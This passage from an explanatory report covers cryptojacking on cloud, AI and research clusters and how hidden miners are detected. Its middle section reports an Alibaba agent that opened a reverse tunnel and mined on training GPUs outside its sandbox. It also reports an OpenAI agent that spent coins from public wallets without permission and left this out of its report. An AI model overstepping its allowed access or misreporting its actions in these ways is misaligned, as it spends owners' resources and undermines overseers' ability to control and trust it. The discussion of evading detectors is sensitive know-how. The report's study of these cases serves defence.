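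Ray's login was still optional in August 2026. That month the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different Ray flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. This flaw let a malicious web page run commands on the laptop of a developer using Ray, and version 2.52.0 had already fixed it, as Saglam (2026) explained in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*.

Ray has since begun to turn its login on by default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 does this for clusters that run on a single user's machine, and version 2.61 does it for all clusters. The second step matters more for mining, because attackers over the internet mostly reach clusters of many machines. In mid-November 2026, the documentation for the current release still described that step as something to prepare for. Owners will be able to turn the login off, and clusters that nobody updates will stay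 as open as they are now.

Anyscale still holds its original position that users should keep Ray inside a closed network. But by requiring a login by default, it has accepted its critics' practical point that many owners won't set up such a network themselves.

### Miners on AI gateways

In 2026, miners also appeared on AI gateways, which are servers that pass requests from a company's staff and programs to AI models, usually running elsewhere. A gateway holds the keys to those models and often has permissions for the company's cloud account.

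Darktrace, a British security company, reported one such case in July. On 12 June, its staff saw a customer's AWS server repeatedly contacting a mining pool. The server ran LiteLLM, a popular free AI gateway, and had access to Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026).

The server accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, and somebody had been making many short connection attempts, probably to guess a password. The server then downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file that seems to have contained XMRig, and minutes later it connected to the pool. Darktrace had no records from the server itself and couldn't confirm that the attacker got in by guessing a password. Darktrace also found no link to any published flaw in LiteLLM.

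The next day, somebody used a long-term key belonging to a different account to try to list and run the customer's AI models and to create a new user. The attempts to use the models failed. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* treats this as a separate event because the evidence wasn't strong enough to connect it with the miner. The two intrusions could be unrelated despite the timing, since a company that leaves remote login open to everyone may well have other security weaknesses.

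Sean Malone, chief information security officer at the security company BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that cloud intruders had worked this way since at least 2018. In his view, the gateway mattered only because so many permissions were concentrated in it.

Microsoft (2026) described three more break-ins at the end of August. In the first, the attackers probably exploited flaws in an exposed LiteLLM gateway. They first copied its keys, then prepared the machine for mining and deleted the scheduled tasks of other people's miners. Later they used a stolen password to open the gateway's database and copy more keys.

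The second victim ran Kestra, a program that runs sequences of automated tasks. The attackers most likely bypassed its login and created a task, much as the Kubeflow and Ray attackers had done. The task read the settings of neighbouring containers, where companies often keep passwords, and started XMRig. The attackers later returned to collect more data.

Only two of the three cases fit Microsoft's summary of them all as attempts to steal credentials and make money from the computing power. In the third, on a document-search system called RAGFlow, Microsoft found no miner. The intruders there altered the program to send them every new AI key that a user typed in.

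Wiz has since recorded similar attacks on decoys it ran for 90 days. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), one attacker exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway to install a miner and then deleted the folder it had come from, while others tried to read the gateway's master key from memory. The decoys are good evidence that attackers are looking for gateways, but they can't show how many companies have lost anything.

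None of these cases shows anyone mining on the GPUs that run AI models. A gateway doesn't need a GPU, and on both machines where Microsoft found mining, the attackers had adjusted the CPUs in a way that helps with mining Monero. Such a server would earn a few dollars a day at most from mining, so the keys stored on it were probably worth much more.

### Opening an account and never paying

A person can also get free computing without breaking into anything. Cloud providers usually bill customers after they have used the machines, so someone can open an account under a false name and mine without paying until the provider suspends it. The provider bears the loss, and the method doesn't depend on a customer leaving a control panel exposed or losing an access key.

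From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, mined cryptocurrency on cloud computing he didn't pay for. He registered numerous accounts with two well-known cloud providers under various names, email addresses and companies, including one called MultiMillionaire LLC. He used more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined nearly $1 million in Ether (Ethereum's coin), Litecoin and Monero, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

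He also had to keep the providers from cutting him off. He persuaded them to raise his accounts' limits, and when they asked about odd usage and unpaid balances, he made up explanations. He told one provider that he was building an online training company that would teach 10,000 students at once. Neither the company nor the students existed, but the story was plausible because such a business would have needed a lot of computing quickly.

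The providers lost about $3.50 for each dollar that Parks mined, compared with $53 for TeamTNT's victims and about $8 for Khoo's mining at CSIRO. Part of the difference may be that Parks was mining in 2021, when GPUs could still earn Ether, but the Justice Department didn't publish how much of each coin he mined.

He moved the money through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, an online payment service and bank accounts, and split up the transfers to avoid reporting rules. He spent some of it on a Mercedes-Benz, jewellery and first-class hotel rooms. In a YouTube video in September 2022, he told viewers that he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing "a really nice crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of that year.

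Police arrested him on 13 April 2024, and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024). That December he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which the department said carries up to 20 years in prison. On 15 August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to one year and one day and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes. The court put off deciding how much he must repay the two providers.

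## Did an AI agent start mining during its own training?

Researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, reported in December 2025 that an AI agent had mined cryptocurrency on their training GPUs without being asked to. They traced the activity to the agent's own commands, which makes an ordinary break-in unlikely. But they published so few details that outsiders can't tell why the agent did it or be sure which model it was.

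The account takes up a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report about a coding agent called ROME. ROME's model has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). ROME solved 57% of the problems in a standard test of fixing software and 25% in a test of working at a command line.

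The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. ROME received a programming task and a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it could run commands without affecting anything else. It ran a command, read the result and chose the next one until it had finished. Software then tested its work. The team's system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and included controls on what each could reach over the network.

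### From firewall alert to agent

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others looked like mining traffic. The team first suspected an intruder or a mistake in the controls on outbound traffic. An intruder was a reasonable guess, since Trend Micro had already documented cryptojacking campaigns aimed at Alibaba's cloud servers.

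The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the unexpected traffic consistently matched specific episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs of those episodes showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

The match in time alone would be fairly weak evidence, because an agent in training runs commands almost constantly. The logs are much better evidence. Also, a miner that an intruder installed separately would probably have kept running between the episodes.

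*Let It Flow* reports that the agent opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from a machine inside Alibaba Cloud that let a computer outside send commands back in. Firewalls often miss such tunnels because they mostly block connections that start from outside. The paper also reports that the agent used GPUs for mining, which took computing away from training and raised the team's costs.

It is unclear how the agent reached those GPUs. In the team's system, the GPUs generate the model's answers and update its weights, while the model's commands run in sandboxes. Either some sandboxes had GPUs or the agent got out of one. The team writes that the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox, but doesn't explain how the agent got past the network controls described elsewhere in the report.

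The mining probably earned very little, because it took place after Ethereum had stopped paying GPU miners and before Pearl had opened.

### Did the agent want money?

The team called the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" (RL is reinforcement learning). The phrase is confusing because an instrumental action is normally a means to some further end, while a side effect serves no end. The rest of the passage fits "side effect" better, since it describes both behaviours as unnecessary for completing the tasks and doesn't mention any wish for money or computing power.

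Several news reports gave the agent a motive anyway. The Block took the phrase to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more computing resources and money would help it with its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an agent that "went rogue" and started a side hustle. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", an AI safety term for aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any other aim.

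The idea that the agent mined to get more computing power makes little sense, because mining uses up computing power. The agent would have had to sell the coins and rent machines with the money, and there is no sign in the report that it tried. Money would also have been useless for most of its tasks, which were programming problems with automatic tests. The team had removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services.

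Other reports linked the mining to the agent's training rewards, but the agent earned a reward only if its work passed every test, and mining doesn't help a program pass tests. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* suggested that reinforcement learning had encouraged the agent to explore actions that brought rewards. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejected the idea that ROME had gone rogue, but it also treated mining as a way to get a higher score.

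Reinforcement learning can still reinforce actions that don't help an agent succeed. In REINFORCE, the basic method the team started from, a success makes every action in the attempt more likely, including those that contributed nothing. If the agent started a miner during an attempt that passed its tests, training might have made mining slightly more common. The team's refined method is meant to give more credit to the steps that mattered, which should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

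This mechanism could have made mining more frequent, but it does not explain why the agent first tried it. Live Science called the trigger unclear and suggested that the training data might have included material about mining. That is quite likely, since the team drew on more than 20,000 code repositories and command-line sessions from developer forums.

The agent might also have started a miner without choosing to mine. Some public code contains mining programs, either openly or hidden in a component that the main program installs. If the agent downloaded and tested such code, it would have issued the command that started the miner, and its log would look much as the team describes. The tunnel could be innocent too, since programmers often use tunnels to make an unfinished website reachable from outside, and the agent could have copied the practice.

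### ROME or one of its teachers?

News reports say that ROME did the mining, but the passage refers only to "the agent". Sceptical readers noticed that it appears in the chapter on preparing training data, before the one on training. Much of that data came from larger models, which worked through tasks in sandboxes so that ROME could learn from their attempts. These models included Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion weights, 16 times as many as ROME. According to the start of the passage, the trouble arose while the team was generating such attempts.

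The team's explanation fails if a teacher model was responsible, because the team wasn't training the teachers. But an early version of ROME seems more likely, since the passage mentions reinforcement learning three times, once as the source of the records that the researchers compared with the alerts. Developers often return to an earlier stage of training to fix a problem, which would explain why the incident appears in a chapter about data.

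### Could a person have caused it?

After the incident, the team built a system that hides security traps in ordinary tasks to teach the agent to avoid them. Some traps are instructions to misbehave, and others are malicious files in the code the agent works on. If the team was already using an early version of this system, the agent might have fallen for a simulated attack. But the report describes the traps as a response to the incident, which makes this less likely.

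The team also writes that no task prompt asked for mining or tunnelling. But an agent also reads files and the output of its tools, and an outsider could have planted an instruction in public code that the agent downloaded. Researchers who read the logs closely would probably have found such an instruction, but the team doesn't mention looking for one.

An employee might also have used the agent to hide his own mining. This seems less likely, because someone with access to the training servers could have started a miner more directly, and the team would have had to mistake his commands for the agent's.

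The story is unlikely to be a hoax, because the team did little to publicise it. It attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when Alexander Long, head of the AI company Pluralis, posted the passage on X.

### What the team has not published

The researchers write that they analysed the logs statistically, but in their account they list only three broad categories of unsafe behaviour, without counts. The details listed in the table below would settle most of the doubts.

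| Missing detail | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The payment address | An address known from mining malware would point to a person, while one created during the episode would point to the agent |
| The commands and the agent's written reasoning | Whether it chose to mine or ran code that contained a miner |
| The model and the stage of training | Whether reinforcement learning could have been the cause |
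| The computer at the other end of the tunnel | Whether it belonged to a public service or somebody had prepared it |
| The coin, the amount and the number of episodes | Whether mining was a repeated habit or a brief accident |

The owner of the outside computer matters because a tunnel needs a computer that will accept the connection. Some public services accept connections from anyone, so the agent may not have needed an accomplice. If the computer was private, someone had probably given the agent its address, and the case that an attacker was involved would be much stronger.

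Alibaba, the team and the lead author, Weixun Wang, did not immediately respond to The Block in March, and no fuller account seems to have appeared since. Repeated coverage has made the case look better established than it is. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, based on press coverage. Its explanation for listing the case cites an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which Axios had mentioned in the same article as ROME.

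### A clearer case at OpenAI

The closest report from another developer concerns spending cryptocurrency, not mining it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June 2026 and had to get it running on a test version of Ethereum. This required a small fee in test coins, which have almost no real value. The model had no coins and no permission to spend any.

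After failing to get free coins from services for developers, the model checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were already public. It found one with enough coins and used them to pay the fee. The logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the coins were worthless. It left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

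The task in this case needed funds, and the model's recorded reasoning connects that need to the act. This shows that an agent can take cryptocurrency as a means to an end, which makes the press version of the ROME story less far-fetched in principle. But the ROME case lacks this kind of evidence, because ROME's tasks apparently didn't require funds and none of its reasoning is public.

Agents also overstep their instructions often enough that ROME's behaviour, though strange, is believable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. ROME is not among the 24 entries from public documents, but all of those come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its absence does not mean that METR rejected the case. METR warns that public accounts are often hard to interpret because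 they contain very little information.

### A different kind of miner

If the team is right, the agent was more like an insider, such as the IT contractor who mined on CSIRO's supercomputers, than an intruder. Unlike human miners, it had no known use for the coins. They must have gone to some payment address, but if the agent created the wallet in a sandbox that the system later deleted, nobody can spend them.

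Investigators can infer less about motive from a miner if an AI agent installed it. A person who installs one almost certainly wants the coins, but an agent may have copied an example, run code without knowing what it contained, or learned a behavior that training happened to reinforce. Investigators have to infer the agent's motive, if it had one, from its logs.

Those logs may be more useful than the traces human intruders leave. The intruders who forced European supercomputers offline in 2020 had a tool for deleting log entries. No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively erased evidence from its own records or disabled the monitoring.

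Someone still has to look at the records, and the ROME researchers did so because of a network alarm. They had noticed nothing in their measurements of training. Such alarms are a standard defence against human miners, and Alibaba Cloud, for example, offers customers alerts about contact with mining pools. The traffic triggers the alarm whether a person or an AI agent started it. The OpenAI model's spending set off no comparable alarm and went unnoticed for three months. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all model activity, with an immediate alert to security staff if a model goes online without permission.

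## How do hidden miners get caught?

Researchers linked to Alibaba discovered the mining on their training servers through network traffic, which is the most direct sign of a hidden miner. Owners can also check scheduler records, power use, temperature, GPU telemetry, and counts of low-level processor events. Detection works best when owners combine several of these methods, because a careful miner can evade any one of them and most also flag legitimate work.

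### Connections to mining pools

A pool miner has to stay in contact with the pool's server, so the simplest defence is a firewall that blocks or reports connections to known pool addresses. Owners can also inspect traffic for the standard messages that miners and pools exchange.

Searching network traffic for known pool addresses or for mining messages misses a lot. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptoCatch* that pools change their addresses, that relays and private pools are hard to list, and that most pools now offer encryption, which hides the messages. An alarm based on traffic volume would do no better, since mining Monero at one pool produced only about 41 packets (small units of network data) a minute in their recordings.

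Encryption doesn't hide the size, timing and order of the messages between a miner and its pool. The pool sends a job, the miner returns results, the pool confirms them, and the cycle repeats for hours. In *MineShark*, Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise this cycle and ran it on their university's internet connection from March to December 2023. It found the addresses of 105 mining pools before the commercial security products on the same network did. Those products took an average of five days longer when the mining traffic was unencrypted and 19 days longer when it was encrypted, and they never detected 13 of the addresses.

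The comparison somewhat favors MineShark because the university blocked each pool once a commercial product had found it, which left MineShark no traffic to examine. The 105 pools are therefore only those MineShark found first, and the number the other products found first is unknown.

Miners can also disguise the cycle by padding their messages, splitting them up and adding dummy ones. When Xi and colleagues tried all three at once, MineShark's detection rate fell from 98.9% to 90.5%.

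Sometimes other organizations report hidden miners. Coutinho and colleagues used reports from partner institutions and government agencies that machines at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro were communicating with infected mining machines. The university also scanned its own traffic for contact with mining pools. Together, the reports and the scan produced 144 notifications of mining between 17 January and 28 February 2018. The scan restarted its count every midnight and produced six or seven notifications on most days, so nearly all of them probably came from the same few machines, which Coutinho and colleagues numbered at about three.

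Staff then went to the suspect machines, checked their live connections, searched for files with names such as "Monero", and read the browser histories. One person mining bitcoin had left the pool passwords in a file, which let staff see when each session had started and ended. On 24 January staff reinstalled some of the machines, but the mining resumed the next day because the attackers could still get in.

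### Scheduler records and program names

A cluster's scheduler records which nodes have jobs, and its monitoring system records which nodes are busy. If a node is at full load without a job, somebody has started a program outside the scheduler. Staff at Clemson noticed Monero mining on their cluster this way. The check fails when the miner submits the program as an ordinary job, because the scheduler then has a job on record for the busy node.

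Job names don't help much in catching miners, because users choose them and can give a miner the name of a climate model. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) identifies software from the program file instead. A small change to the file would stop an ordinary hash from matching, so SIREN uses a fuzzy hash, which combines hashes of many small pieces of the file. Similar files therefore get similar fingerprints, and comparing two fingerprints gives a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical).

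The trial of SIREN on LUMI, a large European supercomputer in Finland, covered 13,448 jobs by 12 volunteers. Someone hiding a miner would not volunteer, so a centre would have to make SIREN compulsory. Even then, SIREN can't attach itself to programs that contain all their own libraries, and a user can build mining software that way.

Another approach examines how a program behaves instead of checking its file. Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomist*, collected 721 measurements a second from each node of Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They trained a classifier to recognise 11 scientific programs and had it label a job "unknown" when its confidence was below 75%. The classifier labelled nearly all runs of five mining programs and a password cracker as unknown.

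The classifier also labeled as unknown nearly all of the 58,366 jobs that Volta's ordinary users had run over six months. The researchers counted this as a success, since the classifier hadn't learned those programs. But staff who treated every unknown job as a possible miner would have had to investigate almost every job on the machine. The method can only single out miners once it has learned most of the programs that people use.

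### Power and temperature

Mining makes an idle node draw more power and heat up, but it may hardly change the readings of a node that was already busy.

Changes in power use over time can help tell programs apart. Ates and colleagues compared their method with an older one that used only power data. They used the F-score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications and is 1 when there are none. On the 11 scientific programs, the older method scored 0.931, and the best classifier using all the measurements scored 1.000. The power-only method couldn't label a program as unknown, and power readings from different servers aren't consistently comparable, so it would be hard to use on a large machine.

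What the owner can detect also depends on where they measure power. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of how GPU programs can attack power infrastructure, found that a pattern clearly visible in a GPU's own readings was smoother in readings for the whole server. A meter on a rack of servers may therefore show that a large, steady load has started without showing what kind of program caused it.

### What GPUs report about themselves

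Software can record an Nvidia GPU's utilization, memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds every second without slowing the GPU down. In these readings, a miner tends to show a steady load, while AI training often shows a repeating pattern as one step ends and the next begins.

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) tested simple rules based on GPU and memory readings. The rules caught eight of ten mining set-ups and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark that loads the GPU much as a miner does. The test was too small to give a reliable error rate. The researchers also didn't know whether the rules would work on a GPU that was training an AI model at the same time, as the owner of an AI cluster would need them to.

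*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, meant to help regulators find undeclared AI training rather than mining. The researchers took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, which judged whether a GPU was training an AI model, was right 98.2% of the time and mistook other work for training in 3.06% of cases. The owner of a training cluster could use it to look for miners by investigating any GPU that was supposed to be training but didn't appear to be. But the accuracy figure covers all non-training work together, so it doesn't show how well the method recognises miners.

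Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier on training disguised as mining or as a common scientific calculation. The first version recognised only 18% to 27% of the disguised training. After they retrained the classifier on other disguises, it recognised 99.1%. They didn't test mining disguised as training, which is the disguise a miner would need.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports a clear difference between AI training and mining in power use and temperature. On an Nvidia L40S, the training program drew 349 watts and heated the GPU to 66°C, while the miner drew 87 watts and reached 35°C. But the miner was a stand-in built from the same multiplication code as the training program, and GPU use was recorded as 0% throughout. A real miner earns money by keeping the GPU busy, so its readings would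 probably be much closer to those of training.

All these methods depend on reliable readings. Rahman and Tajdari note that someone who controls the machine's software can forge them. Readings can also mislead without forgery, as on the cluster where Ray's dashboard showed idle GPUs while programs filled their memory.

A power meter at the wall socket gives a reading that software on the machine can't change. Rahman and Tajdari compared wall-meter readings with the GPU's own power readings for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall meter read 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU's own reading. Some of the disguises kept the main processor busy and raised that gap to between 180 and 230 watts, so the wall meter picked up activity that the GPU's readings missed.

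*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that neither the computer nor the GPU can be trusted. It examines whether test tasks that need a known amount of computing or memory can show how heavily a GPU is being used. The owner would then rely on how the GPU performs on these tasks instead of what its software reports.

### Performance counters

Performance counters are registers in a processor that count low-level events, such as how often the processor fails to find data in its fast memory. Mining runs one algorithm over and over, so its counts settle into a stable pattern. Renaming the program or encrypting its traffic doesn't change that pattern.

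Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test, described in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, where HPC stands for hardware performance counters. They mined 11 cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, Ethereum, Litecoin, Monero and Zcash, on two laptops with different Intel Core i7 processors. For comparison, they ran 11 demanding ordinary tasks, including video calls, a game, video encoding and a molecular simulation. They recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds and did this 50 times for each program, which gave 1,100 samples per laptop.

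Two standard classifiers were trained on 90% of the samples and tested on the rest. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an accuracy of 1.000 on one laptop and 0.999 on the other. A support vector machine, which computes the best boundary between two groups, scored 0.999 and 0.990. Five-second samples worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The random forest also recognised Bitcoin mining when it was trained on one mining program and tested on another.

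A cluster owner would have to record new samples for each generation of hardware, because the classifier trained on one processor worked on another machine with the same processor but not on a different processor model. Monero has also changed its mining algorithm since the tests. The new one, RandomX, runs random programs, but it generates them all by the same rules and they all need the same large amount of memory, so its average counts are probably still recognisable.

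A miner can make the pattern harder to detect by running slowly or mixing in other calculations. Gangwal and colleagues admit this but argue that the lower income would make mining less attractive. That argument is stronger for an honest miner, who has hardware to pay off, than for a thief. Someone who mines at 20% speed for five months on a stolen machine earns as much as someone who mines at full speed and gets caught after one month, if the coin's price and the network's size stay the same. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers seem to have reasoned this way, since they requested only 60% of a cluster's processors.

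### Why known jobs help

The owner of a cluster knows roughly what should be running on it. On a research machine, every job belongs to a named user and an approved project, and on an AI training cluster, a few teams may run the same handful of programs for months. A job that doesn't resemble the expected work is worth a closer look. Route Fifty (2020) reported on a system at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compares running programs with a catalogue of permitted ones. *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (PNNL, 2020) describes a neural network developed at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to detect misuse.

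A general cloud provider has no catalogue of expected programs, because it rents machines to strangers who may run almost anything. It may be able to tell that a customer's machine is mining, but it can't easily tell whether the customer or an intruder started the miner.

Research centres could allow only programs that their own administrators had prepared, but Ates and colleagues argue that this would make a supercomputer much less useful to scientists, who often write their own. They also warn that firewalls can lose packets, and that even small losses are unacceptable for the very large data transfers scientists need. An AI company with a few training programs could probably restrict programs and use firewalls more easily.

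Miners that multiply matrices (large grids of numbers), as Pearl's do, could be harder to detect on AI clusters. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 set-ups in which an H100 ran AI models without training them. In 101 of these (35%), the amount of calculation per byte of data moved was in the same range as for training. This measure therefore can't distinguish between programs that do similar arithmetic, and Pearl miners and AI models both mainly multiply matrices.

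The training program that Benda and colleagues used in their test only multiplied large matrices repeatedly, which is also most of what a Pearl miner does. A detector that had learned to accept that program's readings as legitimate training might well accept the miner's too.

Real training on many GPUs is harder to imitate, because the GPUs must keep exchanging results. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, partly because of this traffic. Mining doesn't need this traffic, so a node that was supposed to be part of a large training run but exchanged nothing with the other nodes would look suspicious. The miner would still have to contact a pool, too. None of the GPU experiments reports a test on a miner that imitates training on many GPUs.

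### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a large cluster runs 100,000 jobs a day, ten of which are mining, and a detector catches 99% of mining jobs but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Each day it will flag nearly all ten mining jobs and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the centre needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

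Laboratory tests can hide this problem because mining makes up so much of their data. Half of the samples in the experiment by Gangwal and colleagues came from miners. With 550 mining samples and 550 others, the same detector would raise about 545 true alarms and five or six false ones.

A second signal changes the result if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. If it has the same error rates and staff investigate only the jobs that both signals flag, it clears 99% of the 1,000 honest jobs and keeps 99% of the miners. The last row of the table shows a less independent second signal, which repeats 30% of the first detector's false alarms.

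| Jobs that staff investigate | Miners per day | Honest jobs per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Also flagged by an independent second signal | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Also flagged by a partly dependent second signal | 9.8 | 300 | 3% |

If the signals are independent, one person could check the day's 20 alarms in a little over three hours. However, a mining job would go undetected about every five days instead of every ten.

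Performance counters and network traffic together are better for detecting hidden mining than a GPU's power draw and reported use. A long, steady simulation would raise both power draw and reported use, as mining does. A molecular simulation may also look like mining in the performance counters, but it would not need to contact a mining pool.

Xi and colleagues found that their mining detector, MineShark, raised far more false alarms on a real network than laboratory tests had suggested. In July 2023 they updated it with a model that had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest traffic in the laboratory. After the update, the share of traffic that set off an alarm rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, and nearly all of those alarms were false. They kept the model because it also tripled the number of mining addresses they found.

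Software checked the alarms before any person saw them. It first discarded addresses where most connections had looked harmless, which removed more than 99.3% of the false alarms and left about 100 suspicious addresses a day. It then contacted suspicious addresses and asked for work, as a mining program would. A server that replies with a mining job is almost certainly a mining pool, even if its traffic looks ordinary.

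Shi and colleagues use the same kind of test and report that it cuts the false-positive rate to below 5%, from an industry average of about 30%. On the cluster in the example, even 5% would mean up to 5,000 false alarms a day. The test can also miss a pool if the software tries the wrong port or message format, or if the pool is private and set up to answer only its own miners.

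## Do most intruders really want computing time and not data?

Most of the intruders Google found on its customers' cloud machines between 2021 and mid-2024 were mining cryptocurrency. In most of the break-ins that Google's incident responders handled in late 2025, the intruders were after data. No comparable count seems to exist for research supercomputers or AI clusters. Such counts also leave out intruders nobody noticed, who are more likely to be quiet data thieves than miners.

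### Google's counts

Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) is the source of the best-known figure: of 50 recently compromised customer machines, 86% were mining cryptocurrency. Intruders used 10% to scan the internet for other vulnerable systems and 8% to attack other targets. Google wrote that data theft didn't appear to be the objective, although it remained a risk. The sample is small, so even if Google had drawn it at random, the share of miners among all the compromised machines it knew about could plausibly have been from 74% to 93%.

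Mining's share of compromises was lower in later counts. It was 65.4% in 2023, according to Google Cloud's *H1 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024), and nearly 59% in the first half of 2024, according to a passage that Google's Anton Chuvakin quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024). The other intruders weren't necessarily stealing data. In over 25% of the 2023 incidents, they used the victim's machines to try to infect third parties, and Google warned that mining's prominence could distract people from this.

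Google then changed its categories. Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025) lists what intruders did after getting in during the second half of 2024. Attempts to move to other machines made up 62.2%, searches for private keys 13.7%, and tampering with access tokens 11.3%. Mining is not a category, but miners also want to reach more machines, so the 62.2% may include many of them.

The newest figures, in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), cover cases that Google's Mandiant business handled on several companies' clouds in the second half of 2025. Intruders targeted data in 73% of these cases. That includes 45% in which they stole it without immediately demanding money and 28% with signs of extortion. Another 10% involved payment fraud through business email, and in 5% intruders used the victim's cloud services to attack others. The report doesn't list mining,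 and all the categories it does list add up to 96%, so few of the cases could have been mining.

| Period | What Google counted | Share for mining | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 compromised machines on Google's cloud | 86% | Scanning for vulnerable systems, 10% |
| 2023 | Compromises on Google's cloud | 65.4% | Attempts to infect third parties, over 25% |
| First half of 2024 | Intrusions, by motive | Nearly 59% | Not quoted |
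| Second half of 2024 | Intruders' actions after getting in | No such category | Attempts to move to other machines, 62.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | Mandiant's cases on several clouds | Not listed | Data theft without immediate extortion, 45% |

Miners were still active in late 2025. Google saw several at work within about 48 hours of the announcement of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software. The last row of the table describes different victims. During those six months, intruders on Google's own cloud got in through flawed third-party software in 44.5% of incidents. In Mandiant's cases, intruders exploited a software flaw only 2% of the time, and 83% of the break-ins involved stolen logins, deceived employees or other problems with identity.

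Organisations usually hire Mandiant because a break-in looks serious. A small company that finds a miner on a rented server can delete the server and start again without hiring outside help. Mandiant's count also came too early to include the thefts of AI access that the company investigated in 2026. Those thieves also want computing, but they sell it instead of mining with it.

### What have research centres counted?

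The few figures from research centres don't show whether most intruders wanted computing time or data. One, from the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, NCSA, covers only how intruders got in. NCSA says its security chief, Adam Slagell, reviewed past incidents before the centre built its Blue Waters machine and found that 80% of its incident response had dealt with stolen account logins.

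*Understanding Cyber Threats Against the Universities, Colleges, and Schools* (2023) sorts reported attacks by motive, but its tally can be no more accurate than the reports it draws on. For example, it lists ARCHER as infected with mining malware in May 2020, although the University of Edinburgh had denied this.

Counting alarms instead of intruders would also overstate how common mining is. For example, Coutinho and colleagues counted 144 mining notifications at their university, most of which probably came from the same machines and users. Mining software contacts its pool every day and can set off a new alarm each time, while someone who copies a folder once sets off one alarm at most.

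Security teams also choose which cases to talk about. In the training talk *Security operations*, Gabriel (2023), a member of EGI's security team, described mining on a grid, a federation of research centres where one user can run jobs at many sites. An administrator noticed an unusual load on his nodes and found text in the program file that pointed to cryptocurrency mining. The mining had used about 100 core-years, the work 100 processor cores do in a year.

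Investigators traced all the jobs to one machine in France. Its logs showed a login with full administrative rights from a Chinese address, and the machine contained tools for breaking into other computers. But the network records didn't match the logs, and nobody had ever used that address on the internet. The investigators worked out that somebody had planted the tools after the mining was discovered. Gabriel blamed an insider who thought he could outwit them. If they had trusted the logs, they would have recorded the case as an attack from China.

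The same talk has a section called "Highly Sensitive Incidents", which is a single slide marked as intentionally blank. Those incidents could be of any kind, but a centre has more reason to keep quiet about espionage than about mining. Mining may therefore be overrepresented in the published cases, even compared with the incidents that security teams know about.

### How discovery distorts the count

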